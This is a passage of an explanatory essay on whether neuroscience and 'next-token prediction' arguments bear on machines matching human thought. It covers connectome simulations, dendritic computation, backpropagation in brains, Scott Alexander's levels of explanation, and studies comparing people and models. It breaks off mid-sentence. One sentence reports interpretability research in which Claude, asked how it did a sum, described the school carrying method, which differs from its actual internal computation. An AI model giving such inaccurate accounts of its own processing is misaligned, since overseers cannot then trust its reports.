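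If Henrich is right about culture, a machine can match an educated person on familiar tasks more easily than it could if each person had to rely on raw brainpower. Most of what an educated person knows came from others, and a language model can train on a far larger written record of that knowledge than anyone could read in a lifetime.

The same performance is also weaker evidence that the machine can learn and invent as people do, because the people who wrote the training data had already done much of the learning and inventing. A better test is whether it can add something new and correct to the record, or learn a skill that nobody has written down. A person working alone for one lifetime adds very little to the record, so a single model might pass that test and still fall far short of what humanity did over thousands of years. But thousands of copies of a model that pass on their discoveries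 would resemble Henrich's Butterflies, and might achieve a good deal even if each copy were a poor inventor.

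## How well does neuroscience understand how people think?

Cannell argued that the human brain is an enlarged primate brain with little else added, partly because neuroscientists who looked for other differences found none. That is good evidence only if they would probably have found such differences had they existed. Many critics of AI draw the opposite conclusion from gaps in neuroscience, arguing that engineers cannot build what nobody understands. Both arguments depend on how much neuroscientists can currently explain.

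### From spikes to ideas

Neuroscientists understand best how neurons signal. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley wrote equations for the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the membrane of a squid's nerve fibre, and used them to calculate the shape and speed of a nerve impulse. Detailed models of neurons still use similar equations.

There is also strong evidence that brains store memories partly by changing synapses. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that short bursts of stimulation strengthened synapses for hours in the rabbit hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's group labelled the hippocampal neurons that were active while mice received shocks in one box. When the researchers later put the mice in a different box and switched those neurons on with light, the mice froze in fear.

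Researchers know roughly which parts of the brain matter for which abilities. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events, though he could still hold a conversation and learn new manual skills.

Neuroscientists know much less about how a brain produces a thought, a plan or a new idea. In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found a promising clue about planning by recording from as many as 250 hippocampal neurons at once in rats that knew where to find food. Each of these neurons normally fires when the rat is in a particular place. Before the rat set off, the neurons often fired in a quick sequence that traced the path it was about to take. This looks like part of a plan, but it doesn't explain how the rat came up with that path, let alone how people make more complex plans.

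A result can also seem to explain more about thought than it does. In 2023 researchers at Stanford implanted electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly because of a motor neuron disease. A computer detected the speech movements she was trying to make and turned them into text at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. Nobody has solved the separate problem of how she decided what to say.

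According to *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022), a good model of a mental function should specify the computation, work from raw sensory input in realistic settings, and reproduce both the behaviour and the neural activity. It should also show how learning, development and evolution could have produced the function. No current model of how people have ideas comes close to meeting these conditions.

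Neuroscientists don't fully understand how people think, partly because they lack data. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have mapped synapse by synapse is about a cubic millimetre of cortex. They had fully checked the shapes of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

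### Would complete data be enough?

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip that engineers understand completely. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and mapped the connections between all 3,510 of its transistors, which gave Jonas and Kording a simulation accurate enough to run video games. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

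An engineering student can explain what the chip does. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers), and moves on to the next. The adding circuit is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience's methods would produce a description like this.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
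|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | The chip has one physical type, used in different circuits |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the rest stopped only some games | No transistor is specific to a game; each helps with a simple operation such as adding |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightness levels | The transistors shown as examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
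| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences between regions | Other real influences, including one between two of the chip's number stores in *Pitfall* |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip uses those signals to process information |

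The methods revealed real structure in the chip, but not its cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions. A researcher who did not already know how the chip worked might have wrongly concluded that one of its transistors was specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough to understand a brain without better methods of analysis. They add that, for most areas of the brain, nobody knows how the outputs depend on the inputs.

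The chip also shows that people can simulate a system that none of these methods explains. The simulation needed only the wiring and a rule for how each transistor behaves. This supports Chalmers's emulation argument, which requires a copy of the brain's processes but no theory of thinking. Copying a brain would be much harder, though, because neurons vary far more than transistors and nobody has a complete rule for how each one behaves.

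Some neuroscientists think the comparison is unfair. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called it "provocative, but misleading", as quoted in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains vary their responses to the same situation and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that removing a transistor often stops a behaviour altogether, while losing some neurons is more likely to change it slightly.

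Studying a brain's wiring and activity may also reveal more than studying the chip's did, because a brain stores much of what it has learned in its synapses, while the rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's program. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start-up of three games, whereas neuroscientists can design tasks to isolate an ability. Even so, the study is a good warning against treating a striking pattern in brain data as an explanation.

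Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, went further and proved that, under certain assumptions, reverse engineering is undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can succeed on every system. They also give examples of systems that people can reverse engineer. Their proof doesn't show that brains are beyond understanding, just as van Rooij and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that human behaviour is unlearnable.

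### Forty years with the worm's wiring diagram

A second test, using the worm *C. elegans*, is whether researchers who know an animal's wiring can predict what it will do. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986 after about 15 years of work. They traced roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells), and pieced the diagram together from five animals.

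OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole worm to understand how its behaviour emerges from its physiology (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, *OpenWorm*, 2014). Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation can reproduce basic crawling. In the version they describe, the simulated neurons send signals to the body but receive none back, and following smells, responding to temperature and learning remain goals.

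A 2024 model called BAAIWorm does send information from the body back to the neurons. Its simulated worm zigzags towards food much like a real one. But it includes only 136 of the worm's neurons, and its makers could check their models of single cells against electrical recordings from just five. They adjusted the properties of the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms, so the wiring diagram alone did not produce the result.

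Others have tried to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings, without modelling its biology. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Simeon's group estimated that they would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to predict about two minutes.

The worm's nervous system is hard to simulate despite its small size, partly because the wiring diagram shows where neurons connect but not how strongly one affects another. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and measured the responses of others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the diagram did not predict, partly because the worm's neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that included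 neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry many of these signals. They also report that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age.

Incomplete recordings make the problem worse. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) presents a model that predicts a worm's movements from its neural activity. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the researchers found it hard to learn a model of all of them. They simplified the task by assuming that each neuron's activity is independent of the others' once the worm's behaviour is known.

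Forty years after the wiring diagram appeared, nobody can simulate everything the worm does. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects a map of the human brain to explain thinking by itself. It is weaker evidence about how hard the task is, because few people have worked on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains of any kind. It is even weaker evidence about AI, because nobody built a language model by copying an animal's neurons.

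### What happens when a fly's wiring runs on a computer

Fruit flies have far more neurons than worms, but simulations of them have recently made faster progress. In 2024 an international group published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. That year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple spiking model. They set the strength of each connection by the number of synapses between the two neurons, and gave every neuron the same basic firing rule. The model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. Another 2024 model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, combined the wiring of 64 types of visual neuron with training on a visual task, and predicted activity in the fly's system for seeing motion.

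In March 2026 the company Eon Systems made the much bigger claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a virtual body, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm online that the company had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and the news drew millions of views.

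Eon Systems' more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes combining published models, including Shiu's brain model and another group's virtual body. A handful of simulated neurons trigger walking, turning, grooming or feeding, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon's team chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. They describe the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the virtual fly does. Learning, hormones and hunger are largely missing.

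Shiu is now Eon's head of engineering and helped write the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. He conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggested in the same article that any random network might make the body walk if someone connected it the same way.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a *C. elegans* worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. All the learning happened in this network, so the worm's wiring could have been almost anything. Brunton and colleagues say that we can learn nothing about either animal from their model, and that realistic behaviour is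 therefore poor evidence that a simulated brain works like a real one.

A better test compares the real wiring with a scrambled version, without training either. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in an October preprint, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a fly's brain and nerve cord, using the settings of Shiu's 2024 model. Two fixed rules linked the neurons to a virtual body. One turned smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and the other turned activity in leg neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour.

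With the real wiring, the flies reached 95 percent of the sources. When the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the flies reached only 18 percent. When they replayed the successful flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2 percent. So both the particular pattern of wiring and feedback from the senses mattered. These results are much stronger evidence than a video of a fly walking, although other groups still need to check them.

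The same preprint also shows what the wiring leaves out. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in real flies was already known, and only seven passed outright. In one failure, the escape signal did not reach the jumping muscle's neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. In a separate test, a smell activated 68 percent of the neurons in a region where it activates 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. Weakening one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original strength corrected this. In the virtual body, a neuron that makes real flies turn towards one side made the simulated fly turn the other way.

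### How much does one neuron do?

The fly models treat each neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. Real neurons can do more. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues recorded from human cortex that surgeons had removed while treating epilepsy and tumours. In some dendrites they found a kind of electrical spike that nobody had described before. It was largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger it, and shrank as the input grew.

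A dendrite like this can respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. Logicians call this function "exclusive or", and a single artificial unit with a threshold cannot compute it. Suppose the unit fires when the total w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above a threshold θ, and each input is 0 or 1. To compute exclusive or, it must not fire when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than θ. Because θ is not negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, and the unit fires when both inputs arrive.

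Three artificial units can compute the "exclusive or" of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The first unit computes f(x₁ + x₂) and the second computes f(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where f turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. The third subtracts twice the second result from the first. This gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one input is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1.

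David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) measured how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. They started with a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex, then trained networks to predict its spikes to the nearest millisecond. A good match took five to eight layers, and one successful network had seven layers of 128 units. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the simulated synapses, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from the way these receptors make inputs on a dendrite interact.

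Beniaguev and his colleagues measured how hard it is to copy everything that affects a neuron's spikes, and some of those details may make no difference to thinking. A transistor also has complicated physics, but in the MOS 6502 it works as a switch. The figure of 896 therefore doesn't show that a brain is 896 times as capable as a network with one unit per neuron. They also copied a simulated neuron, and a living one might be harder or easier to copy.

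Both studies give good reason not to compare brains with artificial networks by counting neurons and units. They could raise estimates of how much computing a machine would need to match people, which would affect the fourth of the five claims. They do not support the idea that such a machine is impossible, because ordinary artificial units reproduced the extra functions. They would count against today's kind of neural network only if dendrites provided an ability, such as quick learning, that larger networks of simple units could not acquire.

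### Do brains learn by backpropagation?

To learn from mistakes, a network needs a way to determine which of its connections caused them. Doerig and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, and artificial networks usually solve it with backpropagation. Whether brains do something similar matters to the third claim, because a brain with a much better method might have a special ingredient that today's networks lack.

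The main objection to backpropagation in brains is that the correct change to one connection depends on the strength of later connections, and nobody has found a way for a synapse to detect the strength of another synapse farther along the path. A computer can simply look it up. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a connection of strength 0.5 and then another of strength 2, so the output is 1. If the correct output is 1.2, the output is 0.2 too low. The slope of the squared error for the first connection is 2 × (−0.2) × 2 × 1 = −0.8, where the second 2 is the strength of the later connection. Francis Crick made this kind of objection in 1989, when he argued that backpropagation was unrealistic as a theory of the brain.

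An exact copy of that strength may not be necessary. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random connections instead. In the tiny network, if the random strength were 0.7, the slope would be −0.28, which is too small but still has the right sign. In larger networks some signs are wrong at first, but Lillicrap's group found that the forward connections adjusted until the random feedback became useful. Their networks learned to recognise handwritten digits almost as well as with backpropagation. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested this and similar methods on a large collection of photographs, and the methods did much worse than backpropagation.

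Brains use some error signals. Many dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. But one signal sent to millions of synapses does not show which of them should change. A 2023 preprint by Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues gives some evidence for more specific signals. Mice controlled a display with the activity of a few selected neurons. More activity in some of these neurons helped the mouse get a reward, while more activity in others made it harder. Signals in the neurons' dendrites differed depending on whether the neuron helped or hindered. A brain would need signals like these to assign credit, but methods other than backpropagation would need them too.

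Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed one such method in 2024, in which the brain first settles into the activity it should have produced, and synapses then change to make this activity more likely next time. In simulations, their method fitted several learning experiments on people and animals better than backpropagation did. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) describes another approach, which is to guess what a neuron optimises, simulate the changes each guess would produce, and keep the guess that fits best. However, several guesses might fit equally well.

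There is good evidence that brains learn from errors, but nobody has shown that they use backpropagation or anything close to it. People often learn from far fewer examples than language models need, which suggests that the brain's method, if it is different, is better in at least one way. But Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize backpropagation, suggested in 2023 that backpropagation might be the better method overall, because GPT-4 contained far more knowledge than any one person, with about a hundredth as many connections as a brain.

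### Two arguments from ignorance

The argument "We do not know how brains do it, so machines cannot" assumes that people can build only what they understand. That assumption has many counterexamples. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it reduces pain. Anyone who used this argument in 1990 to rule out machines that recognise faces or translate between languages would have been wrong. Machines now do both, although neuroscientists still cannot fully explain how people do either.

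However, nobody understands brains well enough to list the mechanisms that thinking requires and check whether a language model has them all. Confident claims that language models have everything necessary, or that they lack something essential, therefore need support from the models' performance.

The opposite argument is that nobody has found anything special in the human brain, so there is nothing special there. Its strength depends on how likely researchers were to find a special ingredient if there was one. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that the ingredient exists. Let *d* be the chance that present methods would have found it if it does. If nobody has found it, either it exists and the methods missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or it does not exist, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that it exists is the first of these divided by their sum:

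P(exists | not found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

Someone who starts at 50 percent should drop only to 47 percent if the methods had a 10 percent chance of success, but to 9 percent if they had a 90 percent chance.

| Probability before looking (*p*) | After finding nothing, if *d* = 0.1 | If *d* = 0.5 | If *d* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

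The right value of *d* depends on the ingredient. Anatomists have compared human brains with those of other apes for more than a century, so they would almost certainly have noticed a large extra structure. For a new way of changing synapses or organising information, *d* is probably much lower. Jonas and Kording had complete data from their chip, but the usual methods still did not reveal its adding circuit. Gidon's group described a new kind of spike in human dendrites only in 2020, so no earlier survey of human neurons would have listed it.

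Cannell can therefore make a good case that people do not have a large new brain part, but the same evidence hardly counts against a new learning rule. Byrnes proposes an ingredient that people share with mice. For any such ingredient, *d* is zero when we compare human brains with those of other mammals, so the formula gives *p*.

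## Are people "just" predictors too?

Some critics of AI say that whatever neuroscience discovers about brains, a language model can't really think, because it only predicts the next word. A popular form of this objection is that the models are "stochastic parrots", which string likely words together without understanding them. Defenders reply that people can be described just as dismissively. Some say that a brain is only neurons firing. Others make the more interesting claim that brains, too, are constantly predicting what comes next.

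"Predicts the next word" describes both how a language model first learns and how it produces an answer. In the first stage of training, the model gives every possible token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) a probability of coming next in a piece of text. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, so a *p* of 0.05 gives an error of about 3.00. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability slightly, say to 0.0505, which lowers the error to about 2.99, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. When someone uses the model, a program chooses a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Neither description explains what happens inside the model when it computes those probabilities.

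### Alexander's levels

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander set out the fullest version of the reply in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. On the forum LessWrong, eggsyntax had already argued in *eggsyntax's Shortform* that, in an important sense, all people do is predict the next bit of input. Alexander was answering readers who accepted that developers also train models in other ways, such as with human feedback, but saw this as an extra layer on top of a prediction machine. He thinks these readers confuse several levels of explanation, which overlap only partly with Marr's levels.

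| Level | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| The process that shaped the system | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | Companies, which want to make money |
| The learning signal | Errors in predicting what the senses will report next | Errors in predicting the next token |
| What the system learned | Knowledge of the world, and methods such as arithmetic | Probably also a model of the world, with methods for using it |
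| How the physical or numerical parts carry it out | For example, doughnut-shaped patterns of activity in cells that track location | For example, spiral-shaped patterns of activity that track the length of a line |

Alexander's main point is that a description of one level need not fit the level below. Every part of the human brain evolved because it helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can even choose celibacy. Similarly, a child may learn to add partly by trying to predict how the teacher will finish "three plus three is", but afterward, adding doesn't feel like predicting.

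A commenter on Astral Codex Ten used arithmetic to show why a predictor might need to learn a method. Suppose developers train a small model only to predict the first digit after the equals sign. For 899 + 100 the digit is 9, and for 899 + 101 it is 1, so changing the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many to memorise. A model that gets nearly all of them right, including pairs that weren't in its training data, must be doing something that amounts to addition.

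Alexander's own example is Anthropic's research into how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains and compare this with the usual length of a line. It places each of these numbers on a curve that winds through six dimensions. Using a separate dimension for each possible count would take a hundred dimensions for a hundred-character line, and Alexander says that models can't reliably handle the fine differences in a single number that rises with each character. To compare the two numbers, Claude rotates one curve against the other. A much simpler version would be a dial with one pointer for the characters used so far and another for the line's full length. Turning the second pointer back by a fixed amount would make the two coincide just before the line was full.

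This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce a mechanism that calculates something. Alexander's claim that what models learn looks like "good, normal thinking" is less clear. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers examined how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

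Others expect prediction to produce much more than arithmetic. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical interview in which a physics professor thinks in silence about a student's question and then gives a new answer. To predict that answer before anyone had given it, a model would have to reason about physics at least as well as the professor. This is true, but very few predictions are that demanding. A model could predict most interviews with physicists fairly well from what physicists usually say, and fail only where the answer was new.

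### Do brains learn by predicting?

The second row of Alexander's table relies on predictive coding, a theory of how the brain processes information. In the basic form that Shipp (2024) describes in *Computational components of visual predictive coding circuitry*, higher areas of the cortex predict the activity of lower areas and send those predictions down, and the lower areas send back the errors. According to *Predictive coding and attention in developmental cognitive neuroscience*, only the error travels up from each step.

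Suppose a higher area estimates the brightness of a lamp as 3. Its connection to a lower area has a strength of 2, so it predicts that the lower area's activity will be 6. The actual activity is 10, so the error is 4. The higher area raises its estimate by a tenth of the error times the connection's strength, or 0.1 × 4 × 2 = 0.8. The estimate is now 3.8 and the prediction 7.6, so the error has fallen to 2.4. Perception is the repetition of this adjustment, which brings the estimate closer to 5 and the error closer to zero. If similar errors keep occurring, the strength of the connection also gradually changes, which is learning.

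In this example, the higher area is predicting what the lower area is doing now, not what it will do in the future. Shipp's examples of what a brain might predict include the path of a moving object, but also the three-dimensional layout of a scene. So predictive coding resembles next-token prediction less closely than Alexander's phrase "next-sense-datum" suggests.

Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from experiments that leave out an expected sound. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* reports on neurons that respond when the sound is missing, which is hard to explain unless the brain was expecting it. Many older experiments played an unexpected sound instead, which made it hard to tell whether neurons were responding to the surprise or to the new sound itself.

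The evidence about language is weaker than it once seemed. In several studies, researchers recorded people's brain activity while they listened to stories. The researchers represented each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures information about it, and found that a word's embedding was related to brain activity well before the listener heard the word. They took this as direct evidence that the brain was predicting. But *Language Models*, a 2026 commentary in the journal eLife, reports that Inés Schönmann and colleagues reanalysed the data and could explain the result without predictive coding. Neighbouring words carry information about each other. If a listener has just heard "salt and", the embedding for "pepper" will be related to the brain's response to "salt", whether or not the brain expects "pepper".

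Experiments on predictive coding have mostly used situations designed to involve prediction, which leaves open what the cortex does the rest of the time, as *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers’ assumptions* points out. The theory began as a narrow account of vision and now covers perception, movement, learning and mental illness. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* describes disagreement over what counts as rigorous support for it. It is also unclear how networks of real neurons would carry out predictive coding, according to *Cortical networks with multiple interneuron types generate oscillatory patterns during predictive coding*.

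Brains make predictions and respond when those predictions are wrong. But Alexander goes further than the evidence when he says that the brain learns by constantly trying to predict its next input. One of his critics on Astral Codex Ten more cautiously called prediction "a tool the brain uses sometimes".

Another commenter asked why, if brains try to minimise surprise, people don't sit in dark rooms eating plain oatmeal. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's answer is that animals also act to make their predictions come true, and that evolution has built in some expectations, such as being warm and fed. Someone starving in a dark room would therefore get large prediction errors. This saves the theory by treating wants as a kind of prediction. But if "prediction" includes wanting dinner and going to get it, saying that people only predict doesn't make them much like a language model in its first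 stage of training, which never acts to change the text it has to predict.

### Learning from life and learning from text

Action is probably the most important difference. The same critic argued that people use predictions to help them choose what to do, whereas a language model's prediction *is* what it does. This is a good description of a model that has only had the first stage of training. Given the start of a recipe, such a model continues it. The description is less accurate for current models, because reinforcement learning changes their probabilities to favour whatever earned a reward. The If Anyone Builds It website gives the example of a dirty joke that obviously ends in a swear word. ChatGPT may be able to predict the word but still choose a different ending, because its training discouraged swearing.

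Acting also makes learning more efficient. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, while a model learning from text can learn about this only if the text mentions a dropped cup. The model's output doesn't affect what text it receives next. One commenter compared this to the difference between running an experiment and only collecting observations. Developers have partly closed this gap by training models on tasks where the models write a program, run it and see the result, but these models still have far less experience of the physical world than a toddler does.

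People also have bodies that make some outcomes matter more than others, and hunger, pain and company all affect what they learn. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, each of which may train a different part of the cortex. If so, copying the brain's way of predicting would leave out much of what guides its learning. Models get rewards too, but developers choose them. A reward for solving maths problems won't necessarily teach a model what an infant learns from wanting to be held.

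People's synapses keep changing throughout life, while developers normally fix a model's weights before releasing it. The model can still use whatever is in the current conversation and save notes to read later, but neither changes its weights. This limits what a model can learn after release, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason. Henry Molaison could still reason despite his memory loss.

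### What the reply achieves

The critics' argument can be set out in three lines:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Anything that only predicts cannot reason.
3. So a language model cannot reason.

If "only predicts" refers to how the model learned, the second line is hard to defend. If predictive coding is right, people also learned by predicting, and they can reason. Even if it is wrong, Alexander can still point to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped organisms leave descendants, and it produced people who can prove theorems. So we can't tell what a process's products can do just from what it selects for.

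A critic might instead mean that the model only looks up which words usually follow which. That would be a serious limitation, but the first line would then be a claim about how the model works internally, and the line-break study is evidence against that claim. Or the critic might mean only that the model produces one token at a time. People also speak one word at a time, and this doesn't stop them from reasoning.

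The reply that people are predictors too shows that "only predicts" does not imply "cannot reason", because the same inference would rule out reasoning in people. It does not show that any particular model can reason, since it applies equally to a phone's autocomplete, which does not reason.

A simple keyboard program might count how often each word has followed the previous two, then suggest the most common one. If someone says it can't do arithmetic because it only predicts, one can fairly reply that people may learn by predicting too, and they can do arithmetic. That reply is as good here as it was for Claude, but the keyboard still can't add. After "899 plus 100 is", it uses only the words "100 is", so the 899 can't affect its suggestion. We can tell that it can't add from how it works, or just as easily by giving it some sums.

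The argument that people are also "only neurons firing" has the same limits. It is a good answer to someone who says that a machine can't think because it only multiplies numbers. But it doesn't show that a particular machine can think, since a jellyfish also has neurons that fire and can't do algebra.

### People and models on the same tasks

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested language models on a task in which people had to work out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". Participants saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape, picked the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the right answers. There were 112 rules, each with 25 sets, and an earlier study had tested about 22 people on each list of objects. The models received the same objects as text, along with the correct labels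 for earlier sets.

Some rules only combined features with words like "and", "or" and "not", as in "blue or small". Others depended on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object".

| Learner | All 112 rules | 34 simpler rules | 78 rules that depend on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 77.4% | 85.8% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4 | 76.4% | 90.8% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 79.5% | 88.6% | 75.6% |

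These models, now several generations old, did about as well as people. GPT-2, an even older model, could handle only the first 14 sets, on which it scored 62.2 percent and people scored 72.6 percent. "Next-token predictor" describes GPT-2 at least as well as it describes GPT-4, so the label can't explain why GPT-4 did about as well as people and GPT-2 did worse.

Loo and her colleagues also wanted to know whether the models learned the way people do. They trained Gemma-7B further on people's answers, including their mistakes, and tested it on lists it hadn't seen. It then accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in people's responses, more than the best earlier models, which had logical operations built in. A version trained on the correct answers was right more often but accounted for only 57.6 percent, so getting the rules right doesn't fully explain the match to people.

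The training on people's answers helped with new rules only when those rules used familiar logical parts. It had almost no effect on a rule about which colour was in the majority. For "same colour as another object", Gemma stayed close to chance while people eventually did well. When Loo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to state its rules, its answer was equivalent to the correct rule for 44 percent of the simpler rules and for none of the 78 others. It tended to list descriptions of objects it had seen, such as "large circle or medium triangle". Some people may do the same, but there were no usable reports from people for comparison.

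When many critics say that models only match patterns and don't reason, they mean piling up descriptions like this. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether people do the same. They gave 142 people and 46 language models two-choice questions about everyday situations, drawn from a set of 433. For example, soup is on a table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder?

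People answered 71 percent of the questions correctly, while guessing would give 50 percent. They usually knew that soup on the stove gets warmer, but they often said the same of soup on the table. Models tended to make the same mistake. Small changes could greatly change people's answers: 79 percent correctly said that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent said so of stew. In a repeat with 70 other people, participants often made the same errors when they saw a question again, so they weren't just guessing.

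To find out what made a model's answers resemble people's, Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside one, Gemma 4 12B. Its accuracy was 61 percent, and its scores across question types closely tracked people's, with a correlation of 0.89. They examined its attention heads, the parts of the network that combine information from different places in the text. Some heads responded mainly to details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as whether the object north of Ali was a painting or a mountain, and others to details that should, such as whether it was north or south. Switching off the first group made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the second had less effect than switching off heads at random.

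This is strong evidence that sensitivity to irrelevant details made Gemma's answers resemble people's. It is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers couldn't switch off parts of the participants' brains. Some of their mistakes may also have been sensible readings of odd questions. People normally mention a stove because it matters, so a participant might assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people can reason more abstractly when they stop to think, and found that Gemma also represents abstract information.

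Even so, the study makes it hard to argue that a model doesn't reason just because irrelevant details mislead it, since people would often fail the same test. The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90 percent correct) and GPT-5.2 (87 percent), shared people's mistakes less than Gemma did, and their answers resembled people's less closely.

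## If a network's activity resembles a brain's, does it think in the same way?

People and models can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so similar answers are limited evidence of similar thinking. Neuroscientists can also compare the activity inside brains and artificial neural networks. They record brain activity while people or animals look at pictures, or while people read sentences, then give the same material to a network and measure how closely the network's activity matches the recordings. Researchers call this match brain alignment.

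A defender of the third claim, that engineers can match people with today's kind of neural network, might point to brain alignment. If networks already use the brain's methods, they are less likely to lack a special ingredient. Neuroscientists know too little about those methods to check directly whether networks use them, so the argument depends on what a statistical match between network and brain activity can show.

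### Two measures of brain alignment

One common measure is how well a network's activity predicts the recordings. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, used it to compare networks with neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area that helps monkeys and people recognise objects. In outline, the steps are:

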